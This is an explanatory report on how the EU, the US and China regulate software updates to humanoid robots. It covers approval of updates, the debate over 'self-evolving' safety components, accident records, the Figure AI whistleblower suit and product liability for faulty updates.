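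The definition doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve the plan. An inspector might first see it after an accident, when the maker has a strong incentive to conclude that it had planned the change. The European Commission was preparing guidance on the regulation, and Baker McKenzie expected that guidance in 2026. An example of a planned software update would be one of the most useful things to include.

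An update that is not a substantial modification can still require an additional approval for robots the maker has yet to sell. Each new robot must meet the requirements with the software it carries when it goes on the market. If an independent body has examined the type, the maker must also tell that body about changes that may affect conformity. A maker could therefore need an additional approval for robots it sells in June, but not for installing the same software on robots it sold in January.

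### When somebody else changes the robot

A person or company that makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties, including the new conformity assessment. In the EU, a contractor who reprogrammed a museum's Unitree robot to kick faster than Unitree had planned could become its legal manufacturer if the change also required new protection of a kind specified in the law.

Murphy reads these duties as limited to the modification and its effects on the rest of the machine. The regulation's wording is stricter for a single robot, because it limits the duties to the affected part only when that part is a machine within a larger assembly, such as one robot on a production line. A company that substantially modified a stand-alone humanoid would be responsible for the whole robot, including joints and a battery it had never examined.

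Importers and distributors are treated as manufacturers if they change a product in a way that might affect its compliance, even if the change is not substantial. Private owners who modify their robots for their own use are exempt.

### Does a frozen network evolve?

Makers can assess most machines themselves, but for six categories the European Union requires an independent body, called a notified body, to take part whatever standards the maker has followed. Two of these categories concern machine learning. One covers separately sold safety components that rely on machine learning to protect people and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The other covers machines with such systems built in, where the notified body has to assess only those systems.

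The dispute is over the meaning of "self-evolving". The weights of nearly all learned controllers on humanoids stay the same until the maker sends new ones. Murphy, an in-house lawyer at the Irish branch of the safety-equipment company Pilz, reads the term as covering AI-based safety systems in general. Pilz has an interest in strict rules for machine safety, but another part of the regulation also supports this reading. It forbids changes that a machine makes to its own settings or rules, including while it is learning, if they could lead to a hazard. If "self-evolving" meant only machines that retrain themselves on site, the category would therefore contain few safety functions that anyone could lawfully sell.

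The opposing argument relies on the ordinary meaning of the words. A frozen network does not evolve, and when the maker replaces it, the change comes from the maker. The law's history also supports this view. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202* shows that the Commission's 2021 proposal defined "artificial intelligence system". The adopted regulation drops this definition and uses the narrower phrase. Legislators could have kept the broader term if they had wanted to include every trained network.

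AgiBot's fleet shows why the distinction between frozen and evolving systems is hard to maintain. Each robot runs a frozen network, but the fleet's behaviour changes as it learns from its own work. If a maker updated such a fleet every night, the system would evolve in practice while formally remaining frozen. The word "partially" might be enough to include it, though a court would have to decide.

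If frozen models do not count, a maker could assess its own learned person detector, as long as it built the detector into its robot rather than selling it separately. Separately sold devices that detect people are on another list, and their makers can avoid a notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Such standards are unlikely to exist soon for neural networks.

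The dispute matters only for safety functions, which the regulation defines as functions that serve a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A network that folds towels does not perform one, however often the maker retrains it. The balance network is harder to classify. Balancing is part of the robot's ordinary work when it walks, but becomes part of a protective measure when the robot sits down to protect a person nearby. If one network handles both, a notified body might reasonably ask to examine it.

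For makers that do need a notified body, the choice of procedure affects how quickly they can release updates. Under type examination, the body examines a specimen and has to approve later changes that may affect conformity. Under unit verification, it examines each machine, which would be impractical for a large fleet. Under full quality assurance, it approves and audits the maker's system for designing and testing. A maker that changes its detector every month would probably prefer this last procedure, because the body does not have to approve every version.

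The Commission could resolve the dispute by amending the list of categories. It would first have to consider accident records covering at least the previous four years, and hardly any exist for humanoids.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Until July 2026, a humanoid with a learned safety component was subject to both the EU's Machinery Regulation and its AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, ended most of this overlap by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. Products in Section A have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI directly. For products in Section B, only a few articles of the Act apply, and the high-risk requirements have to be set through the law covering that product.

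The Commission must therefore add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts itself unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within two months. The acts must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. They are to apply by 2 August 2028, but the Commission could bring them in earlier. If it does not, the Machinery Regulation will apply for about 18 months without them.

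The law firm Cooley says the change resolves a double burden. The French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP similarly expects manufacturers to need one conformity assessment instead of two, but cautions that the effect depends on what the delegated acts contain.

The move also changes which test applies to updates. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the intended purpose. This test is stricter than the Machinery Regulation's because the plan must be part of the assessment, and because a change can count as substantial even if it requires no new guard or stability measure. The knife-handling update could have counted as substantial under the AI Act, for example by making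 the robot less accurate with people nearby. The delegated acts do not have to reflect the article that requires a new assessment, so the Machinery Regulation's weaker test will probably remain for humanoids.

The dispute over frozen networks also affects how the AI Act applies. As adopted in 2024, the Act treats a safety component as high-risk only if product law also requires an outside assessment. If a frozen detector does not need assessment by a notified body, it may not have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements.

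The Omnibus also rewrote the AI Act's definition of a safety component. An AI system now fulfils a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The law's preamble excludes systems meant solely for convenience or better performance. But a component also qualifies as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, whatever its purpose. That seems to include a balance network, since a 66-kilogram robot that loses its balance can fall on somebody.

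Machinery's move does not exempt every AI system on a robot. The AI Act also lists uses that are high-risk in any product, including remote biometric identification and emotion recognition, and its rules for those uses apply from 2 December 2027. If an update added remote face recognition to patrol robots, or let a companion robot infer its owner's feelings, the new function could need an assessment under the AI Act even if the robot's movements had not changed.

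### Approving changes before they happen

Two existing systems aim to spare makers a new approval for every update without letting them decide everything themselves. Neither covers humanoids in general, but each could serve as a model.

**Change control plans.** The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed it to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application. The FDA's guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024, recommends that the plan describe the changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The changes have to be specific, and the device has to keep its intended use.

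If such a rule applied to the humanoid that walks at 0.5 metres a second, the maker might ask before the first sale to raise the speed limit in steps to 0.8 metres a second. The request would cover only dry and level floors and loads of up to 10 kilograms. At 0.8 metres a second, a robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 0.32 metres to stop once it begins braking. The protocol could require that the robot stop within 0.4 metres in 3,000 consecutive trials, that it perform its tasks no more than two percentage points worse than before, and that ten robots try each step first. The protocol would also have to describe the training data and how the maker will inform customers.

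The maker could send a version to every robot without a new application only if that version passed. The maker could not lower the pass mark afterwards without going back to the regulator. A version for wet floors, or one that walks at 1 metre a second, would fall outside the plan, and the maker would have to determine whether it needed a new application.

The method works best when the maker knows in advance what it will change, such as a speed limit, a load limit or a detector that must recognise a new type of container. It is a poor fit for a humanoid that will learn household chores nobody has listed yet, because a plan covering all of them would be too vague to test. Testing also takes longer than for most medical software. The maker of a program that reads X-rays can run a new version on thousands of stored images overnight, whereas 3,000 one-minute walks take 50 hours of robot time.

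**UN Regulation 156** governs software updates for cars and other road vehicles, and the EU has required it for all new cars since July 2024. An authority first audits the maker's software update management system, meaning its procedures for recording, checking and releasing updates, and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For every update, the maker has to record what it changes and why, which vehicles it is for, and whether it affects any characteristic that an authority approved. If it does, as a change to the brakes might, the maker has to go back to the authority before releasing it. The maker can release other updates without asking the authority.

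The regulation also requires the vehicle to return to the earlier version or go into a safe state if a remote update fails or is interrupted. The vehicle must have enough power to complete the update, and the user must be told about the update beforehand and the result afterwards. If installing the update while driving could be dangerous, the manufacturer must show how it prevents that. An update that needs a skilled person, for example to recalibrate a sensor, can proceed only when such a person is present.

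Most of this would easily apply to humanoids. A technician would have to be on site if the new version required recalibrating the head camera. The maker would need a numbered record of every version and a written decision on whether each one affected the approval.

It is hard to decide what "affects the approval" means for a robot. Cars have separate international rules with measurable tests for braking, steering and lights, so an engineer can check whether an update changes a particular test result. Until ISO 25785-1 or a similar standard specifies such tests for humanoids, even a robot maker with excellent update procedures could lack an agreed list of characteristics to check.

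| | Change control plan | UN Regulation 156 |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority approves beforehand | Specific future changes and how the maker will test them | The maker's procedures for managing updates |
| What the robot maker does for each update | Runs the agreed tests and applies the agreed pass marks | Records it and decides whether it affects the approval |
| When the maker has to go back | The change is outside the plan and could matter for safety, or the plan itself needs changing | The update affects an approved characteristic |
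| Main weakness for humanoids | Cannot cover abilities that the maker has not yet specified | Needs agreed tests that do not exist yet |

Audited procedures and a change control plan could work together. The procedures would make it harder to release the wrong file or skip a check, and the plan would limit what the maker may change. The EU's exception for planned changes resembles a change control plan in that it lets a maker release updates it has planned for without a new approval. But the FDA reviews the plan before the first sale, while the Machinery Regulation often doesn't require anyone outside the company to do so.

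### The United States

No US federal agency has to approve an industrial or household robot before it goes on sale. The workplace-safety agency OSHA has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules, such as those on guarding moving parts, and on employers' duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can act against dangerous household products, and makers have to report serious defects to it, but it does not normally approve products before they go on sale. Product liability also gives makers a reason to be careful, though it applies only after somebody has been hurt.

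Voluntary standards therefore carry more weight than in Europe. In October 2025, A3 published ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American version of the new ISO 10218. It includes cybersecurity as part of safety for the first time, according to Robot Today. For robots that balance, the industry has a non-mandatory technical report, TR R15.108, on how to analyse the risk of falling. The integrator, the company that sets up the robot for a particular job, is mainly responsible for assessing the application. Since no regulator would tell the integrator that an update had changed the robot's speed, the customer's contract would have to require the maker to do so.

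In 2025, Digit passed a field inspection by a nationally recognised testing laboratory, a private laboratory that OSHA recognises for testing workplace products. Few humanoids have had such an independent check. But this kind of inspection normally covers particular machines where they are installed, and mainly addresses hazards such as electric shock and fire. It does not approve every Digit, and it could not have certified the robot against a standard for active balancing because none existed. It also provides no evidence of how well the robot walks or detects people after Agility updates its software.

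The FDA regulates powered patient lifts as medical devices, so it would probably also regulate a humanoid marketed for moving patients, and the maker might be able to use a change control plan. A maker that sold the same robot as a general household helper could probably avoid FDA regulation, even if some buyers used it to help a parent out of bed.

### China's standard system

China has gone further than other countries in treating humanoids as a separate category. Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) reports that a technical committee of the industry ministry released a national standard system on 28 February 2026, developed by more than 120 research institutions, companies and users. It has six parts: common foundations, computing and AI models, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. Xinhua's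 *China's first national standard system for humanoid robotics* reports that the founder of Unitree and a co-founder of AgiBot are deputy directors of the committee, so robot makers have helped write the rules for their own products.

Robot Today overstates what exists when it calls the system complete and says that other countries have fallen behind it. A standard system is a plan of which standards a country needs and how they fit together. In August the ministry published a draft guideline for developing one. It proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028, including methods for testing and grading robots' capabilities, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The government wants representative uses to reach regular deployment by the end of 2026, two years before the target date for those standards.

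According to Robot Today, a central idea of the system is to grade a robot's intelligence from 1 to 5, and the grade stays with the robot wherever it works. American and ISO standards assess the application instead, so an American integrator would have to start a new assessment whatever the robot's grade. If a maker replaces the AI model of a level 3 robot, the robot keeps its grade but no longer behaves as it did in the test. The published descriptions do not include a rule for regrading it. Such a rule would fit naturally in the computing part of the system, which covers how makers train and deploy models.

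A service platform that opened in Beijing in June 2026 could make such a rule enforceable. It covers a humanoid's whole life, including market approval, maintenance and scrapping, and can give each robot a unique identity, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). If each robot's record also listed its software versions, an authority could find every robot running an ungraded version. China's proposed ethics standard would make a unique identity for each robot compulsory.

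Some updates to robots outside China may soon need another Chinese approval. From 29 December 2026, exporters will need a licence to ship certain legged robots abroad, and the controls will also cover specified joints, software and technologies, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). If the specified software includes balance controllers, a Chinese maker might need a licence to send a new one to a robot already working in Europe. The controls are meant to protect national security, but they could delay safety fixes as well as new features.

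## Who can check what an update did after something goes wrong?

Most updates will reach robots without a new approval, so an accident may be the first time anyone other than the maker examines what an update did. No agency specialises in humanoid accidents as some do in air crashes, so a labour inspector, a market-surveillance authority or a court's expert would probably investigate, using records that the maker holds.

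### A fall two days after an update

Suppose a humanoid robot in a care home steadies residents as they stand up. The maker installs an update early on Monday. On Wednesday morning, a resident leans on the robot's hand, the hand opens, and she falls and breaks her hip.

Her family blames the update, but the timing alone is weak evidence. If the maker sends an update every two weeks, about one in seven accidents will happen by chance in the two days after an update. If it sends one every night, every accident will happen that soon after one.

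The investigator first has to establish what the robot was running. A version number is not enough, because two robots with the same number can have different calibration and settings. Signed installation reports would identify the exact weights and motor firmware, and also the settings if the maker signs those as files. Suppose the only difference between the old and new settings is that the hand now opens when the force on it exceeds 150 newtons instead of 250, a change the maker intended to protect people's fingers.

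The sensor log shows whether that mattered. In this case, the force on the hand rose from 90 to 160 newtons within 0.3 seconds as she leaned on it. A log with one reading per second would have missed the whole rise seven times out of ten.

The command log shows whether the controller ordered the hand to open or a worn finger joint gave way. If the joint gave way, the update may have had nothing to do with the fall. Yang and colleagues list disclosure of the hardware's state as a requirement with no counterpart in the governance of purely digital AI. If a remote operator was helping, the investigator also needs the operator's commands, the images on the operator's screen and the delay between the two. Without these records, the investigator could mistake the operator's error for a fault in the model.

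Engineers can replay the recorded readings through the old and new versions of the software. If the old version keeps the hand closed, the update changed what the robot did at that moment. The replay cannot show what would have happened next. For example, a resident hanging from the closed hand might have pulled the robot down on top of her.

The release tests show what the maker could have known about the update before releasing it. For example, if all 3,000 test grips involved boxes, the tests did not check how the hand behaves when a person leans on it.

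The rest of the fleet may provide the strongest evidence. Suppose the maker's robots had dropped 3 people in 60,000 assisted stands before the update and 4 in 5,000 since. If the update made no difference, the chance that at least four of the seven drops would come after it is about one in 1,000. The care home cannot do this calculation, because it knows of only one fall.

### How long the records last

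From January 2027 the EU's Machinery Regulation will require some of these records. A machine must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and must collect evidence of changes to it. The log of safety software versions uploaded after the sale must cover five years from each upload.

For machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", the control system must also record how software-based safety systems reach their decisions, and the maker must keep this data for a year. If that phrase turns out not to cover frozen networks, makers of most humanoids will not have to keep any decision data.

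Both rules cover only safety software. A grasping network that lets go of somebody's arm might not count as safety software, because the maker can classify grasping as ordinary work. The records exist only so that an authority can check compliance, and the authority must make a reasoned request to see them. The rules give the resident's family no access.

| Record | What it shows about the fall | How long EU machinery law requires it |
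|---|---|---|
| Versions and settings | Which threshold the hand was using | Five years after each upload, for safety software |
| Sensor and command logs | How hard she leaned and what opened the hand | One year, for safety decisions of "self-evolving" machines |
| Remote operator's actions | Whether a person opened the hand | No specific rule |
| Release tests | Whether anyone had tried the new threshold with a person | Ten years for the original technical file, with no clear duty to add tests of later updates |

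The AI Act's own minimum for logs of high-risk systems is six months, but the Commission may choose a different period for machinery.

Robots could keep detailed records without much storage. Recording the position, speed and torque of 29 joints 1,000 times a second produces about 1.25 gigabytes an hour, and video from four cameras perhaps another 9 gigabytes. The minute around an accident would fit in 200 megabytes. Makers have published little about what their robots record or how long they keep it. Companies such as AgiBot and 1X already collect recordings of failures for training, so they may have much of what an investigator would want, but their descriptions include no commitment to preserve it.

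Privacy rules can also destroy evidence. According to Global Times, China's proposed ethics standard would give each robot an identifier and require all data on it to be irreversibly erased when it is scrapped. Unless the final text makes an exception for accidents, a care home that scrapped the robot after the fall would have to erase the log.

### What cars record and report

Since July 2024, every new car in the EU has needed an event data recorder, which saves readings such as speed and braking from the seconds before a crash. In 2024, the US road-safety agency NHTSA decided to lengthen the recording from 5 seconds to 20 for cars that have a recorder.

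A car's recorder usually starts saving data when it senses an impact. That trigger would fail in the care home, because the robot's hand opened gently and the resident, not the robot, hit the floor. A humanoid's recorder would also need to react to a sudden loss of load, a person falling nearby or a staff member pressing a button.

UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's help, offers a closer model. The car must log when the system was switched on or off and when it asked the driver to take over, and investigators must be able to identify the software present at each event. The same rule for humanoids would show whether a person or the software was in control, and which version was running.

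Cars also show why an investigator should not depend on the maker's account. Yang and colleagues describe a crash in San Francisco in which a driverless taxi misjudged the situation and pulled over instead of staying still, dragging a pedestrian across the street. The operator, Cruise, left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA, although the car's video had recorded it, and later paid a criminal fine for that report.

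In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes of automated cars, along with the software version. Companies could mark the version as confidential, so the public data sometimes lack the detail needed to connect a crash to an update.

No comparable order covers humanoids. American employers must report a worker's death to OSHA, the workplace-safety agency, within eight hours and a worker's hospital admission within 24, but this rule doesn't cover the resident, who is not a worker. If the robot were a medical device, the care home would have ten working days to report a serious injury.

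Every five years, European Union member states must send the Commission data on machinery accidents and serious "close calls", and the next set is due in July 2030. The requirement covers the listed categories of machinery and any others a member state is concerned about. A robot updated monthly could go through 60 software versions between two reports.

### Who inspects, and who pays

Outside inspection mostly happens before a sale. ANAB, an American body that assesses inspectors, accredited NVIDIA's Halos inspection lab. In the June announcement by NVIDIA (2026), the head of ANSI, ANAB's parent organisation, says the accreditation confirms the lab's competence and impartiality. Six certifiers, including TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions, recognise the lab as part of their certification process.

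ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, nevertheless reserves its highest grade of independence for those that have no part in designing, making or supplying what they inspect. A lab inside NVIDIA could hardly meet that condition for a robot built on NVIDIA's parts. In the lab's favour, NVIDIA's engineers probably know best how their chip can fail, and somebody else issues the final certificate.

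That outside certifier, TÜV Rheinland, has commercial ties to NVIDIA. It is inspecting NVIDIA's chip platform and safety software as well as recognising its lab, so rejecting the lab's work would mean contradicting a client. Makers generally choose and pay their certifiers. Accreditation limits the resulting pressure, as does national authorities' monitoring of notified bodies in the EU, but neither removes it. Some of the existing evidence is also based on a standard for cars, ISO 26262, which TÜV SÜD used to inspect the chip and its core software.

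The announcement does not mention reinspecting a robot after an update or an accident. A certifier could still help an investigator with little effort. If the maker gave the certifier the hash and test results of every version on the day of release, nobody could change them after a fall without being detected.

### The Figure AI lawsuit

Employees may know about a hazard long before outsiders do. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Gruendel says Figure fired him for warning its executives about dangerous robots.

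Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), the fullest press account, lists Gruendel's allegations against Figure. In impact tests, the Figure 02 robot allegedly produced more than 20 times the force that causes pain, enough to fracture an adult's skull. A malfunctioning robot allegedly cut a gash 6 millimetres deep in a steel refrigerator door and narrowly missed an employee. Figure allegedly dropped the certification of an emergency stop and removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked. Gruendel also says the safety plan shown to investors shrank after they invested.

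His claim that Figure had no formal system for reporting incidents and near misses is the most relevant to investigators. If it is true, the refrigerator accident might have left no official record. Press accounts do not report which software the robot was running. The force in an impact test also depends on the arm's speed, and if the contact behaves like a spring, halving the speed halves the peak force. A remote update that changes the speed could therefore make the tested robot much safer or more dangerous.

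Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and calls the allegations falsehoods that it will discredit in court. But according to the complaint, the company told him in September 2025, weeks after a raise and a good review, that the reason was a change in business direction. Figure could point to a June 2025 post in which Gruendel publicly praised its "safety-forward approach", though the post was mainly about batteries.

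Press reports show no ruling or settlement so far, so the allegations remain unproven in court. The OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks*, an AI-generated entry, labels the matter an "incident" but states that no harm had occurred.

A verdict in Gruendel's case might not settle whether Figure's robots were dangerous. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's note, explains that California protects employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. Gruendel could therefore win even if his technical fears were exaggerated. He could also lose despite being right about the risks, if Figure proves that it would have dismissed him anyway. California law also presumes retaliation when an employer fires someone within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, but the employer can rebut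 that presumption.

The same two provisions appear in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which former xAI engineer Devin Kim filed in June. Kim says xAI fired him just before he was due to present on AI safety to its leadership, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk’s xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects people who report breaches of product-safety law and requires employers to justify dismissing them. These laws can compensate an engineer months or years later, but they do not make the company fix the robot or keep the test data that the engineer was worried about.

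### Who pays for a faulty update

The resident's strongest tool may be *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by their defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

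The directive applies to products first sold or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", and the 1985 directive being replaced covers products from before that date, so neither directive would have covered a robot first sold on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap. The summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* uses the older wording.

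Under the 1985 rules, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The new directive removes that defence when the defect comes from software under the maker's control, including an update or the lack of one needed for safety. Being able to send updates counts as control, so it would not help the maker to show that the hand worked perfectly on the day of sale. Releasing a better version later does not by itself prove the earlier one defective. If it did, makers might hesitate to send fixes.

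The resident still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the robot was defective if the maker does not comply or if the robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

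The maker must disclose evidence it has, but the disclosure duty does not require it to record anything. The resident has three years to sue from when she knew or should have known of the injury, the defect and who was responsible, but machinery law lets a maker delete decision data after one year. If the maker has done so, she would have to rely on the presumptions, and the maker would have no log to rebut them with. A maker therefore has a reason to keep logs if it expects them to show that the robot was sound, and to keep few otherwise.

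A maker cannot reduce what it owes the resident by blaming a hacker who exploited a defect in the robot's security. If the maker is outside the EU, the resident can also sue the importer. National law would govern any claim against the care home for poor supervision.

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, an injured person's right to compensation normally ends ten years after the robot went on sale, and only a substantial modification restarts that period. If a robot sold in 2027 dropped someone in 2038, the day after an ordinary update, the claim would probably come too late. The claimant might argue that the update was itself a new product, since the directive counts software as a product, but a court would have to accept that.

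The same argument would matter much sooner for humanoids already at work in Europe. They remain under the 1985 directive even if the faulty update arrives in 2028. That directive has no disclosure duty and still lets a maker argue that the defect arose after the sale.
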